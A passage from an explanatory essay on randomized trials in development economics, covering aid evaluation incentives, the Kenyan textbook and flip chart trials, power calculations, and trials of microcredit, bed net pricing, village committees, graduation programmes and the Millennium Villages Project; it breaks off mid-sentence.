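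Easterly (2002), in *The Cartel of Good Intentions*, gives examples of the same habit. In 2001 the World Bank published a list of ten of its accomplishments, and all ten were amounts of assistance. A few years after the last payment, it went back to check the development impact of only 5% of its loans. Much of the evaluation that did take place relied on reports from the people who had run the project. In Mali, evaluations from 1985 to 1995 were largely positive while the country's development went badly and local people took a dim view of the projects. (Good projects in a country with worse problems could produce the same pattern, but the evaluations couldn't show whether that had happened.)

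Savedoff and colleagues proposed a voluntary council of governments, agencies, charities and foundations. Its core tasks would be to set quality standards, review the designs and results of studies, choose priority questions and give small grants for designing evaluations. Members would commit to paying for a share of the studies, which would reduce the temptation to wait for others to fund them.

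The group disagreed about whether the council should also run a common fund for evaluations. Supporters thought that there would still be too few studies without one, and that outside evaluators would be more credible. Opponents feared that it would take money from existing work. Several members also wanted to reserve some money for randomized studies, because they thought "rigorous" alone was too vague a standard.

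François Bourguignon and Paul Gertler, who had both held senior posts at the World Bank, signed the report but added reservations. They worried that a council would burden organisations that already did good evaluations and would become a bureaucracy with its own interests. They also wanted more attention to whether anyone used the results, and complained that the council's core tasks did not include sharing information or choosing priority topics.

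The group's leaders replied that they were puzzled, because they said the report already covered these points. They were right about priority topics, which the report listed among the core tasks. But it listed information sharing as optional, so the two economists did disagree with it on that point.

### Which explanations fit what came next?

Evaluation did spread after 2000, so a good explanation of why testing was rare should also say what could make it common.

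Ignorance of the method probably doesn't explain why tests were so rare. Blattman, in *Lant Pritchett’s fondest 10th birthday wishes to the Poverty Action Lab*, quotes Pritchett's point that experiments had been a big fad in American social policy in the 1970s. Development economists could have borrowed them 20 years earlier than they did. Lower costs probably did more to spread experiments, since by 2006 there were more trained researchers and new technology had made data cheaper to collect. But cost can't explain why agencies had paid for large surveys without a comparison group.

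Safety in numbers explains a sudden change reasonably well, because people keep a habit while everyone shares it and may drop it quickly once enough others have. But it explains the absence of change equally well, and it doesn't identify who would drop the habit first.

The public good explanation makes the clearer prediction that trials will multiply when somebody outside the programme pays for them. Organisations that funded trials did later appear, which counts in its favour.

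Pritchett's model predicts more testing when funders become more doubtful. In the example, a fall in their confidence from 50% to 30% is enough to persuade the advocate to test. Savedoff and colleagues described something similar in 2006, writing that scepticism about aid was putting pressure on agencies to measure their impact, and that managers who already faced closure or severe cuts had less to fear from a bad result. The model also implies that funders should demand tests themselves, and in 2001 Mexico passed a law requiring impact evaluations of a range of social programmes.

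But the model is easy to fit to events after the fact. A supporter can explain rare evaluation by saying that funders were too trusting, and common evaluation by saying that they had become sceptical. A fairer test would be to measure funders' confidence separately and check whether secure programmes avoid evaluation more often than threatened ones.

Some organisations also behave better than the model implies. Seva Mandir, an Indian charity, tested whether a second teacher would help in its 42 informal schools by adding one to 21 of them, chosen at random. Those schools opened on more days, but test scores did not improve, and the charity moved the money to more promising programmes. Its managers may have welcomed the result because they had other uses for the money, whereas an advocate with only one programme to promote would have had more to lose.

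Easterly's point about journals best predicts which questions economists would take up. A trial of a new programme counts as original research, so once journals would publish trials, academics had a reason to run them even if the lenders' incentives stayed the same. They still had little reason to check old doctrines, and they mostly didn't. Doctrines also went untested partly because some were hard to test. Savedoff and colleagues accepted that it is hard to design an impact evaluation that would show when a country should fix its exchange rate, and Duflo and Kremer thought that randomized evaluation could not assess central bank independence. But difficulty doesn't explain the neglect of the financing gap model, which could be checked without a trial.

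## How does a trial test a claim, and how did trials enter development policy?

In the mid-1990s, schools in Busia and Teso, two farming districts on Kenya's border with Uganda, had hardly any textbooks. In the 100 schools that researchers studied, about 80% of pupils were in classes with fewer than one school-owned English textbook for every 20 children. Even economists who doubted that more money would improve a badly run school system thought textbooks would help in places like this. In *Many Children Left Behind*, Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin (2007) cite three reviews of earlier research, which counted positive effects of textbooks in 15 of 18 studies, 14 of 22 and 19 of 26. They tested this belief with a trial, in a project that began in 1994 and started the current wave of trials in development economics.

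### Setting up the test

The claim was that giving textbooks to a school would raise its pupils' test scores within a year or two. A Dutch charity, Internationaal Christelijk Steunfonds (ICS), agreed to supply the official government books, roughly one for every two pupils.

The researchers then chose to randomize schools, which makes sense because two or three Kenyan pupils typically shared a bench and would also share a book. If the researchers had given books to only some pupils in a class, the others would have read them too.

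They measured learning with government exams in English, maths and science, and with other exams that the charity modelled on them. The choice of outcome matters because a programme can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. When the same charity offered teachers prizes for good exam results, scores rose at first, but the gains later disappeared. Kremer reports in *Randomized Evaluations of Educational Programs in Developing Countries* that teachers were absent as often as before and had put the extra effort into exam preparation sessions.

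The team split the 100 schools into four groups by listing them alphabetically within each area and putting every fourth school in the same group. The first group of 25 received textbooks in early 1996. The other three groups received grants in 1997, 1998 and 2000, and served as the comparison group while they waited. Every school eventually received textbooks or a grant, which is easier to defend to parents than permanently excluding some schools.

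This was not strictly random, since anyone who knew the rule could work out each school's group. The method would bias the result only if schools differed in a way that followed the alphabet in steps of four, or if somebody had tampered with the list. Neither seems likely, and scores before the programme were similar in the textbook schools and the 25 comparison schools that took the same tests. The largest gap the team reports was 0.17 SD, in eighth-grade science.

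### How many schools?

A trial that is too small can miss a real effect. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. They usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the programme has the effect they hope to detect.

J-PAL's *Power calculations* gives the standard formula. It depends on the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For it to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. If each group has n people and the researchers measure scores in SD, the standard error is √(2/n). To detect an effect of 0.2 SD they need:

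2.8 × √(2/n) = 0.2

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 392 people per group

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or 1,568 per group.

This calculation assumes that the researchers assign people one at a time. If they assign whole schools, they need more pupils, because pupils in the same school have the same teachers and tend to get similar scores. A fiftieth pupil from one school therefore adds less information than the first pupil from another. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between schools. If it is 0.1 and each school has 50 pupils, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

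design effect = 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

392 × 5.9 = 2,313 pupils per group, or 47 schools

Testing more pupils in each school hardly helps. With 100 pupils per school, the researchers would still need 43 schools in each group.

The textbook trial compared 25 schools with 75 in its first year, and its standard error was 0.086 SD. The trial therefore had at least 80% power only for effects of about 2.8 × 0.086 = 0.24 SD or more. It had enough power to detect the effects of 0.30 to 0.36 SD that some earlier studies had reported, but it could easily have missed a small effect.

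### What the textbooks did

After a year, scores in the textbook schools were 0.02 SD higher than in the others, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.19. Glewwe and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing each group's scores with its own scores from before the programme, which ruled out an effect of 0.13 SD or more. They also compared the subjects for which a class had received books with those for which it had not. This ruled out an effect of 0.07 SD or more, provided that books in one subject don't affect scores in another. The results after two years were much the same.

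The strongest pupils did benefit. Glewwe and colleagues divided the pupils into fifths by their earlier scores. The estimated effects, from the weakest fifth to the strongest, were −0.05, −0.02, 0.03, 0.14 and 0.22 standard deviations. Eighth-graders, whom schools had already selected for ability, were also more likely to go on to secondary school if their school had received textbooks (43% against 38%).

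The probable reason is that the books were in English, the third language of most pupils. The team later asked the middle-ranked pupil in each class to read from the English textbook, and only 16% of those in third grade and 28% in fourth grade could. By sixth grade over 90% could read the words, though many may still have struggled to learn from the book.

### Deciding in advance what counts

When the average effect is near zero, researchers are tempted to look for some group that benefited, and if they look long enough they will find one. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless programme, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

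Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They argue that earlier scores were natural to examine, and they also checked a second group of schools, the 25 that received grants in 1997 and spent 43% of the money on textbooks. Again, only the top fifth of pupils gained significantly. This makes the finding more believable, although the grants also paid for other things and the two analyses used some of the same comparison schools.

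Before they see the results, many economists now write a pre-analysis plan that names the main outcomes, subgroups and statistical method. They can deposit it in a public registry, such as the one the American Economic Association opened in 2013. A registry also shows which trials began but never led to a publication. Researchers may still report a pattern they hadn't planned to look for, but readers can see that it was unplanned and treat it as an idea for the next trial. A plan helps readers judge a claim only if somebody compares it with the published paper.

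### Drop-out, non-compliance and spillovers

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay that way. About 35% of the children who were in third grade when the programme began had left school three years later. If textbooks had persuaded weak pupils to stay and sit the exams, those pupils would have lowered the average score in the textbook schools, even if every child there had learned more. Glewwe and colleagues therefore checked who was missing, and found that 26.0% of pupils in the textbook schools and 26.3% in the comparison schools did not take the tests in the first year. In the second year the figures were 31.0% and 33.3%, and the missing pupils' earlier scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Drop-out therefore probably didn't hide a large effect of the textbooks.

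Non-compliance means that some people don't get the treatment researchers assigned to them, or get one they weren't assigned. Some children changed schools, for example. The team counted each child under the school where they started, an approach called intention to treat. Counting children under their new schools would have reintroduced selection bias, since families who move to a school with books may care more about education.

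Intention to treat dilutes the measured effect. If half the people in the treatment group use a programme, nobody else does, and it raises users' scores by 0.2 SD, the difference between the groups will be only 0.1 SD. The trial then needs four times as many people to detect it. In the second year of the Kenyan trial, 62% of older pupils in the textbook schools said they could use a school-owned book in class in the relevant subjects, against 8% in the comparison schools. Another Dutch-funded programme then gave textbooks to 21 of the 100 schools. The gap was closing, so the team concentrated on the first two years.

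A spillover occurs when a programme changes outcomes for people who didn't receive it. When ICS gave uniforms, textbooks and classrooms to seven of 14 struggling schools, so many children transferred from nearby schools that classes in the seven grew by 50%. Spillovers can also benefit people outside a programme. Deworming drugs reduce the spread of infection, so simply comparing people who received them with people who didn't will understate their benefits. Kremer notes that researchers can measure local spillovers by randomizing whole groups and varying how many nearby schools receive the programme. But if a programme affects everyone, for instance by changing world prices, no method can easily estimate its total effect.

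### Flip charts

Since the textbooks had done little for weaker pupils, ICS tried flip charts, large spiral-bound pictures that a teacher shows when they suit the lesson. In *Retrospective vs. prospective analyses of school inputs*, Glewwe, Kremer and colleagues (2004) estimated the charts' effect in two ways. They first used the most common method in education research at the time, comparing schools that already had different numbers of charts, with data from about 80 schools in the textbook project. They then ran a trial in which ICS gave charts to 89 of 178 other schools, choosing every second school on an alphabetical list.

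| How they estimated the effect | Effect on scores (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing charts, no adjustment for other resources | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Existing charts, adjusted for other resources | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Existing charts, subjects with charts against other subjects | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Trial | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Trial, subjects with charts against other subjects | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Adjusting for classrooms, roofs, blackboards, textbooks, desks and teacher training, as in the second row, barely changed the estimate. The estimate was still badly wrong, although researchers often take such stability as a sign that an estimate is sound. A charity that trusted it would have concluded that flip charts were about 20 times as cost-effective as textbooks.

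The trial rules out an effect as large as 0.2 SD, but not one of 0.05 SD. Teachers seem to have used the charts. In interviews, 91% said they had, 92% called them helpful, and most could say which charts had helped most and why.

Glewwe and colleagues suggest two explanations for the different answers. One is that schools and parents responded to the charts by cutting back on other things that help children learn, which cancelled the benefit. The other is selection bias, since a good head teacher may both acquire charts and raise scores. They lacked the data to decide between the two, but selection bias fits better with another of their results. Schools with more charts of their own also scored about 0.15 SD higher in subjects that had no charts. The trial found no gain in those subjects, so the charts probably didn't cause this difference by making pupils keener on school in general.

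The textbook data show a similar pattern. Pupils in Busia and Teso whose families owned textbooks scored 0.12 SD higher, even after adjustment for their parents' education and land. But these comparisons don't show that every non-randomized estimate is far off. Comparing scores across subjects within the same schools removed most of the error in the flip chart estimate.

### From Kenya to Mexico and Washington

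Kremer wrote in the early 2000s that randomized evaluations had once been rare and run by governments with multi-million-dollar budgets. Working with charities made them much cheaper. Nobody expects a charity to serve a whole country, and most have to introduce programmes gradually, so a lottery is often the fairest way to decide who goes first. Researchers could also share costs by running several trials in the same place. For example, they tested the teacher prizes in the same 100 schools as the textbooks, so some schools had both, some had one and some had neither.

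Mexico showed that a government could run a randomized trial too. In 1997 it began PROGRESA, which paid cash to mothers whose children attended school and whose families went for health checks. The government couldn't afford to reach all 50,000 eligible communities at once, so it started with a trial in 506 of them and chose at random which half would receive the money first. Enrolment in the first eight grades rose by 3.4% on average, and by 14.8% among girls who had finished sixth grade, according to an analysis by the economist T. Paul Schultz that Kremer cites. The trial tested the money and the conditions together, so it couldn't show which mattered more. Families in the other half may also have changed their behaviour because they expected payments later. But the programme survived a change of government and expanded, and Honduras, Nicaragua and Ecuador ran trials of similar schemes.

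Economists then built organisations to run trials routinely. Innovations for Poverty Action began at Yale in 2002, and Banerjee and Duflo founded J-PAL at MIT in 2003. The World Bank set up an impact evaluation unit in 2005. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) followed in 2008 and took on some of the work that Savedoff and colleagues had wanted a council to do. *The rise of the randomistas* (Donovan, 2018) reports that 3ie had by then given more than $84 million to evaluations and systematic reviews in over 50 countries.

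J-PAL's network grew from four professors and 33 evaluations in 2003 to 161 professors and 902 evaluations in 2017. Banerjee and colleagues report that the share of papers using trials at the main conference for development economists rose from 8% in 2005 to 63% in 2010, then fell to between 40% and 50% in most later years. They add that most published development research still uses other methods. In 2019 Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer shared the Nobel prize in economics for their experimental approach to reducing global poverty.

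### Was it the method or the moment?

All three laureates have credited the method. Economists became much stricter about claims of cause and effect in the 1980s and 1990s, and Banerjee and colleagues argue that development economists went further than most by running the ideal experiment instead of imitating it with statistics. They think this also forced researchers using other methods to be more careful. They give some of the credit to new funders and the organisations that train field staff.

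In *The rise of randomized controlled trials (RCTs) in international development*, de Souza Leão and Eyal (2019) argue that the merits of trials can't explain their rise, because an earlier wave of trials had the same merits and died out. Between the 1960s and the early 1980s, researchers ran trials in developing countries on family planning, public health and education. In a trial in Nicaragua, maths workbooks raised first-graders' scores by a third of a standard deviation.

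De Souza Leão and Eyal compared the two waves using 123 trials. In the first, the funders were mostly government agencies, and the programmes were often large and lasted for years. Withholding such a programme from half the people who needed it was politically risky. In the second wave, private foundations and international charities played a much larger part, the programmes were smaller and shorter, and the foundations did not answer to voters. The foundations and the economists also needed each other, because new foundations wanted to challenge older donors who relied on expert judgement, and young economists wanted results that would hold up in their profession's debates about causation.

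Donovan also thinks changes in the aid business made the rise of trials possible. Donors were demanding evidence, charities were multiplying, and economists already dominated parts of the World Bank. By 1991, 80% of the senior staff in the Bank's policy, research and external affairs departments had trained in economics or finance. But he gives more weight to persuasion by advocates of trials, who stressed how little anyone knew about whether aid worked and invoked the authority of medicine. De Souza Leão and Eyal doubt that persuasion could have been enough, because researchers in the first wave could have made the same case.

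Their argument about timing is good, because something true in both 1975 and 2005 can't alone explain why trials failed the first time and spread the second. But they dismiss the method's merits too quickly. The flip chart trial corrected an estimate that could have sent money to a nearly useless product, and results like that give a funder a reason to keep paying for trials. Trials had also become better for an academic's career than in 1975, because economists had become stricter about causation.

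PROGRESA doesn't fit the alliance story well either. A national government ran it on a large scale several years before J-PAL existed. Official donors such as Britain's aid department also became major funders of trials. But Kremer's account of why charities made good partners is close to de Souza Leão and Eyal's, even though he is one of the people whose success they are trying to explain.

The alliance explanation is most useful for predicting what researchers would test. If they depended on willing partners, they should have started with things that a charity could give to some schools or villages and not to others. The early Kenyan trials, of textbooks, flip charts, uniforms and school meals, fit this prediction. If only merit had mattered, researchers should have started wherever uncertainty was doing the most damage. By 2016 they were also running much larger trials with governments,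 including one on pay for tax collectors in Pakistan and others on how India pays millions of workers in its public employment scheme, but these still tested programmes rather than doctrines.

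## Which beliefs changed when trials tested them?

A trial of one programme can still be evidence against a doctrine if people believed the doctrine because they expected programmes like that one to work. In the 2000s aid donors were spending heavily on small loans, low-priced health goods, village committees, large one-off transfers to the very poor and "big push" projects in single villages. Researchers ran trials of all but the big push projects, which they had to evaluate without one, and the transfers had the best results.

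### Small loans

In the Hyderabad trial, average household spending was no higher in the neighbourhoods where Spandana had opened a branch than in the others. Households there bought more durable goods and spent less on temptations such as tobacco, and some put more money into businesses they already owned. But the researchers found no improvement in health, schooling or women's position in the household.

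An economics journal published this trial in 2015 with the five from other countries. Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman, who introduced the six, described the effects as modestly positive but not transformative. The Center for Global Development reached a similar verdict in *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty*. Rachael Meager later combined the data and also found small average effects. These results fall far short of Yunus's prediction that poverty would disappear very quickly.

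The Moroccan trial suggests one reason. Families who were likely to borrow invested more in their own farms and businesses and made more profit from them, but they did less paid work for other people, and their total income did not rise.

Supporters of microcredit could no longer blame the results on Spandana's profit motive or interest rate, because the six lenders included non-profits and charged from about 12% a year in Ethiopia to about 110% in Mexico.

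Defenders of microcredit can reply more convincingly that few people borrowed. In Hyderabad, the share of households with a microloan was only about 8 percentage points higher in Spandana's neighbourhoods than elsewhere. If a loan raised a borrower's spending by 20%, average spending would rise by only 1.6% (0.08 × 20%), which a trial of this kind could easily miss. The trials are therefore strong evidence that opening a branch doesn't transform a poor neighbourhood within a few years, but weaker evidence about what a loan does for the people who want one most, many of whom had already borrowed elsewhere. The researchers tested six programmes called microcredit, and none of the six trials could show what happens when lending spreads through a whole country and changes wages and prices.

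### A price for bed nets

Insecticide-treated bed nets protect people from malaria. Many aid agencies used to charge a small price for them because they believed that people would neglect free nets and that a price would direct nets to those who needed them. In his 2006 book *The White Man's Burden*, Easterly praised a charity that sold nets to mothers in Malawi for 50 cents, and contrasted it with a free handout in Zambia, where 70% of recipients didn't use their nets.

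To test the theory, Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, randomized the price at which prenatal clinics in Kenya could sell nets to pregnant women. Some clinics gave the nets away, and others charged up to $0.60, about a tenth of what a net cost. Researchers later visited some of the women at home to see whether they were using the nets. Women who had received a free net were no less likely to use it than women who had paid.

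Cohen and Dupas also measured the women's haemoglobin, because low levels indicate anaemia, which malaria often causes. The women who paid were no more anaemic than the average woman at a prenatal clinic, so charging for nets didn't direct them to the women who needed them most.

Charging for bed nets reduced demand. Cohen and Dupas estimated that 75% fewer women would take a net at $0.75, the usual price for pregnant women in Kenya at the time, than if it were free. That figure is an extrapolation because no clinic in the trial charged that much, but demand had already fallen steeply at $0.60.

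It is less clear whether free nets are also better value. In a hypothetical example, 200 women visit a clinic, each net costs the agency $6, and half of the women who take a net use it.

| | Free | $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who take a net | 200 | 50 |
| Women who use one | 100 | 25 |
| Cost to the agency | $1,200 | $262.50 |
| Cost per net in use | $12 | $10.50 |

Free distribution protects four times as many women as charging for nets, but it costs the agency slightly more per net in use. Cohen and Dupas concluded that free distribution would probably still save lives more cheaply, because nets also protect neighbours by reducing the spread of malaria. That conclusion, unlike the finding that free nets reach far more people, depends on the size of the benefit to neighbours, which their trial did not measure.

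Later trials complicated the theory about waste. In Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water disinfectant door to door and found that people willing to pay more were more likely to use it. A price can therefore screen out some people who would waste a product, though it didn't with nets in Kenya. But charging the same person more didn't clearly make them use the disinfectant more. Dupas also tested the worry that free goods teach people never to pay. Kenyan households that had received a heavily subsidised net were more willing to buy a second one a year later, probably because they had learned that nets were worth having.

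According to J-PAL, this research and similar findings on other products helped persuade policymakers to reduce fees for preventive health goods. J-PAL exists to promote such trials, so it isn't a neutral judge of their influence. The trials tested one argument for charging, that a price prevents waste. An agency might still charge because it needs the revenue, or because clinic staff look after stock better when they earn something from each sale.

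### Village committees

In community-driven development, a donor gives a village money and lets the villagers choose and manage the projects. The donor usually requires them to include people who have little say, such as women and young men. Supporters expected the village to get useful things like wells and latrines, and they expected that running projects together would make its institutions more democratic after the money ran out. The World Bank alone spent $85 billion on such programmes over two decades, according to *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023).

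Sierra Leone was a natural place to try it, because many scholars think that incompetent government and domineering chiefs helped cause its civil war, which ended in 2002. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, studied a programme there called GoBifo, or "Move Forward" in Krio. They chose 118 of 236 villages at random to take part. Each of these villages received grants of $4,667, roughly $100 per household, and visits from a facilitator totalling about six months over three and a half years. The village had to set up a development committee, and one of the three signatories to its bank account had to be a woman. The programme spent about as much on training, facilitation and oversight as on grants.

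Institutions are hard to measure, and the team collected 334 outcomes, 155 of them about institutions. About 8 of those 155 would probably have looked significant by chance, so the researchers decided in advance what to test. They agreed on a list of hypotheses with the programme's staff in 2005, before work began, and filed a full analysis plan in 2009, before looking at the final data. They show that without the plan they could have picked results to support either of two opposite and equally wrong conclusions.

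The researchers also watched what villagers did. They offered each village a matching grant and recorded how much money it raised. They also gave each village a tarpaulin and recorded who decided how to use it. GoBifo villages raised no more money than the others, and women in them were no more likely to attend community meetings or speak up.

The team went back in 2016, eleven years after the programme started. The table gives the average effect on each group of outcomes, in standard deviations.

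| | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and running the project | 0.703 | 0.253 |
| Local public goods, such as wells and latrines | 0.204 | 0.228 |
| Economic activity and household welfare | 0.376 | 0.240 |
| Institutions (all outcomes) | 0.028 | 0.066 |

GoBifo produced the first of the two benefits, and it lasted. In 2009 the average GoBifo village had 3.7 of 12 standard facilities in working order, against 2.7 in the comparison villages, and seven years later the gap was still one facility. GoBifo villages were also about 40 percentage points more likely to have a committee in 2009, but that difference had fallen to 17 points by 2016.

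The effect on institutions in 2009 had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.07 SD, which rules out all but a very small average gain. Supporters of the approach raised two objections. Michael Woolcock argued that four years was too short, because institutions change slowly and unevenly. Anderson and Magruder reanalysed the 2009 data with a more sensitive method and found that several individual measures of institutions had improved.

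The 2016 results give both some support, since the effect on institutions was by then statistically significant. But the effect was still small, and the results aren't good evidence that it grew. The increase since 2009 was 0.038 SD with a standard error of 0.028, which could easily be chance, and the two surveys covered different sets of outcomes. The programme had also given 60 of its villages more money from 2010. Casey and colleagues found signs that GoBifo villages organised slightly better against the 2014 Ebola epidemic, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

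This trial came closer than the microcredit trials to testing a doctrine, because it measured whether the program changed local institutions, which was supposed to distinguish community-driven development from simply building wells. In Sierra Leone, the program mostly failed to change them. Short-run trials in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Liberia found broadly similar results. Outsiders may still be able to change local institutions in other ways. Casey and colleagues point to India, where reserving seats for women on village councils changed how the councils spent public money. Those quotas gave women formal power over large budgets, whereas GoBifo left the chiefs with as much control as before.

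### One large transfer

BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, thought the poorest families needed more than a loan or a committee. Its "graduation" programme gives a family something that produces income, usually livestock, along with training, regular visits, and food or cash for some months so that the family doesn't have to eat or sell the animals. Most versions also include a savings account. The idea is that enough help, over about two years, lets a family support itself afterwards.

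Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, tested versions of this programme in six countries, with 10,495 households. Three years after families received the animals, and a year after all support had ended, they were spending 0.12 standard deviations more than similar families outside the programme. The gain had been about the same a year earlier, at $4.55 per person a month, or 5 to 6%. Families in the programme also owned more and went hungry less often.

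These are modest gains for an expensive programme, so whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on how long the gains last. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the third year's gains in spending would continue forever, and discounted future gains at 5% a year. They also calculated how fast the gains could fade with the benefits still covering the costs. Dollar amounts here and below are adjusted for local prices.

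| | Cost per household | Benefits ÷ costs | Break-even rate of fading, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1,257 | 4.3 | 31.1% |
| Ethiopia | $3,591 | 2.6 | 10.3% |
| Pakistan | $5,150 | 1.8 | 5.0% |
| Peru | $4,960 | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| Ghana | $4,672 | 1.3 | 1.8% |
| Honduras | $2,670 | −2.0 | none |

Most families in Honduras chose chickens, and many of the chickens died of disease. The figure for Honduras is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the third year's losses also last for ever. But in Ghana and Peru, the programme covers its costs only if the gains hardly fade.

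Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2023), in *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia*, went back to the Ethiopian families after seven years. The effect on spending had fallen from 0.25 SD in year three to 0.17 SD, which works out at about 9% a year:

0.25 × (1 − 0.09)⁴ ≈ 0.17

If the gains in Ethiopia keep fading at the estimated rate of 9%, the benefits will be only slightly larger than the costs, rather than 2.6 times as large. The two estimates behind that rate are imprecise, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The gains have lasted better in India, for at least ten years, and in Bangladesh, for at least seven.

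In Ethiopia, the programme's effect on assets fell from 0.95 to 0.43 standard deviations between years three and seven. The assets of families in the programme still grew a little over that period, but those of families outside it grew much faster. The share of families outside the programme in which everyone got enough food every day rose from 34% at the start to 83%.

The belief that this package can leave very poor families better off for years has held up under a good deal of testing, with different charities running it on three continents. It is less clear whether the package works for the reason its designers gave.

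### Is there a trap?

The reason was that very poor families are in a trap. In the simplest version, there is some threshold level of assets. A family below it tends to lose what it has until it reaches a low level and stays there, while a family above it tends to build up its assets until it reaches a higher one:

- below the threshold, assets next year < assets this year;
- above the threshold, assets next year > assets this year.

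A trap like this could arise if a family earns very little from a cow without a cart to reach the market, and nobody will lend them the money for a cart. The benefits of small gifts would then fade, while one large gift could lift the family out of the trap for good. The theory would also explain the disappointing microcredit trials. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022) note that microcredit generally fails unless borrowers already have a business, and think such borrowers are probably closer to the threshold for escaping the trap.

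Researchers looked for an asset threshold in Bangladesh, where BRAC had given about 3,000 of the poorest families assets worth roughly 9,045 taka, or $490. Nine in ten families chose a cow. Over the next four years, families whose total assets after the gift were above 9,309 taka tended to gain more, and those below it tended to lose assets. After 11 years, the gap between the two groups was even wider.

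The threshold is only 264 taka, about $14, above the value of the gift, so a family's future seems to have depended on whether it already owned something small. But those earlier possessions were not randomly assigned, and families who owned a little more might also have been more capable or lived somewhere better. Balboni and colleagues ran several checks for this. In villages without the programme, for example, families who started with slightly more did not pull ahead, and the pattern in programme villages remained after adjustment for education and similar traits.

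Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, searched for the same pattern in seven other graduation programmes: the six from the 2015 study and a later one in Bangladesh. They found no persuasive sign of a threshold in any of them. They point out that their samples may be too small to detect a trap, or that the threshold may lie outside the range of assets these families had. Karlan and Udry helped run the 2015 trials, so they weren't hostile to the programme.

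Karlan and colleagues then reanalysed the original Bangladesh data and disagreed with Balboni and colleagues about the use of logarithms to measure assets and about the role of geography. Logarithms can change the answer because they give more weight to a fall than to a rise of the same size. If families start with equal assets, and half lose 50% while the other half gain 60%, their average assets rise by 5% but the average logarithm of their assets falls. On geography, Karlan and colleagues conclude that where families lived explains the growing gap better than what they owned at the start. They do confirm that the Bangladesh programme had large average effects on assets, income and spending.

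The Ethiopian follow-up is also evidence against a poverty trap, because families who received nothing should have stayed poor but didn't. Barker and colleagues think the programme sped up progress that would have happened anyway. A trap might still exist in places with less economic growth, and the lasting gains in India and Bangladesh are consistent with one.

Other trials that Karlan and colleagues cite cast doubt on the idea that the asset is what matters. In Ghana, families who received goats without the rest of the package had no long-run gains. A programme that offered strong psychological and social support but no lump sum did about as well as the full package. Mahmud and Riley (2025) found strong results from a village-wide programme that focused on savings and behaviour change, with very small transfers. The trials are a reasonable basis for funding graduation programmes, but they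 don't show that bigger transfers always do more good or that one transfer is always enough.

### A whole village at once

The Millennium Villages Project applied the big push to villages. The economist Jeffrey Sachs led it from Columbia University. It ran from 2005 to 2015 in ten clusters of villages in ten African countries, and worked on farming, health, schools and infrastructure simultaneously, at a cost of about $120 per person a year. Its goal was to show that poor rural areas could meet the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing extreme poverty, with the amount of aid rich countries had already promised.

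The Millennium Villages Project did not choose its villages at random and at first had no comparison villages. *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which Sachs co-wrote, gives two reasons. The first is that earlier research, often including trials, had already shown that the individual measures worked, leaving open whether anyone could deliver them together on a fixed budget. The second is that the project couldn't afford to study other villages and later offer them the same help, and its leaders were uneasy about studying people they could not help.

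The budget was a real constraint, but the first reason is weak. Even if every part of a package works, nobody can tell how much the package adds without knowing what would have happened anyway. For instance, some African governments were giving out free bed nets in the same years, so malaria could have fallen in the project's villages without the project.

Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes made this criticism in 2011. They compared project villages in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria with the surrounding regions and found that many of the indicators had been improving in those regions too. The following year the project's own team published an evaluation with a mistaken claim about how fast child deaths had fallen compared with the national rural trend. Outside researchers spotted the error, and the lead author acknowledged it.

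The final evaluation, *The Millennium Villages Project* (Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, 2018), was much more careful. In 2015 the team looked for villages that had resembled the project's villages in 2005, and chose five for each site. Of 40 outcomes, 30 were significantly better in the project villages, with the largest effects in farming and health. Gelman and colleagues add that an independent African research centre oversaw the work.

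A separate group, Masset, Hombrados and Acharya, evaluated a later site in northern Ghana and found mostly small or null effects, with no improvement in poverty, child deaths or undernutrition. Their comparison was sounder than that of Mitchell and colleagues because they chose comparison villages at the start and surveyed them every year. But they studied one site for less than five years, while Mitchell and colleagues studied ten sites after ten years.

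Gelman and colleagues think these differences largely explain the disagreement. The project spent its first two or three years building clinics, schools and roads, so many benefits would have come later. Effects also varied a lot between sites, so results from one site are a poor guide to the average. They fairly object that Masset and colleagues treated statistically insignificant results as evidence of no effect. But the favourable evidence comes from the evaluation with the weaker comparison. That evaluation also leaves out four early sites that closed or never expanded because of funding problems or conflict, so it covers only places where the project could continue.

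The project can be judged against its own targets without comparison villages. Sachs and a co-author had presented the approach in 2005 as a plan for meeting the Millennium Development Goals, and after ten years the project had clearly met a third of its targets. Judged as a forecast, the plan did badly. Gelman and colleagues reply that the project was a test of whether a complex programme is feasible and wasn't designed to test the big push. They are right that it couldn't test the whole doctrine, because a village project can't supply the national roads and power lines that a country needs. But if the project tested only feasibility, its results can't show that a big push works either.

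A trial would have been possible, though not easy. If the project had found 20 suitable sites and chosen ten by lottery, the power formula used for the textbook trial gives the smallest effect it would probably have detected:

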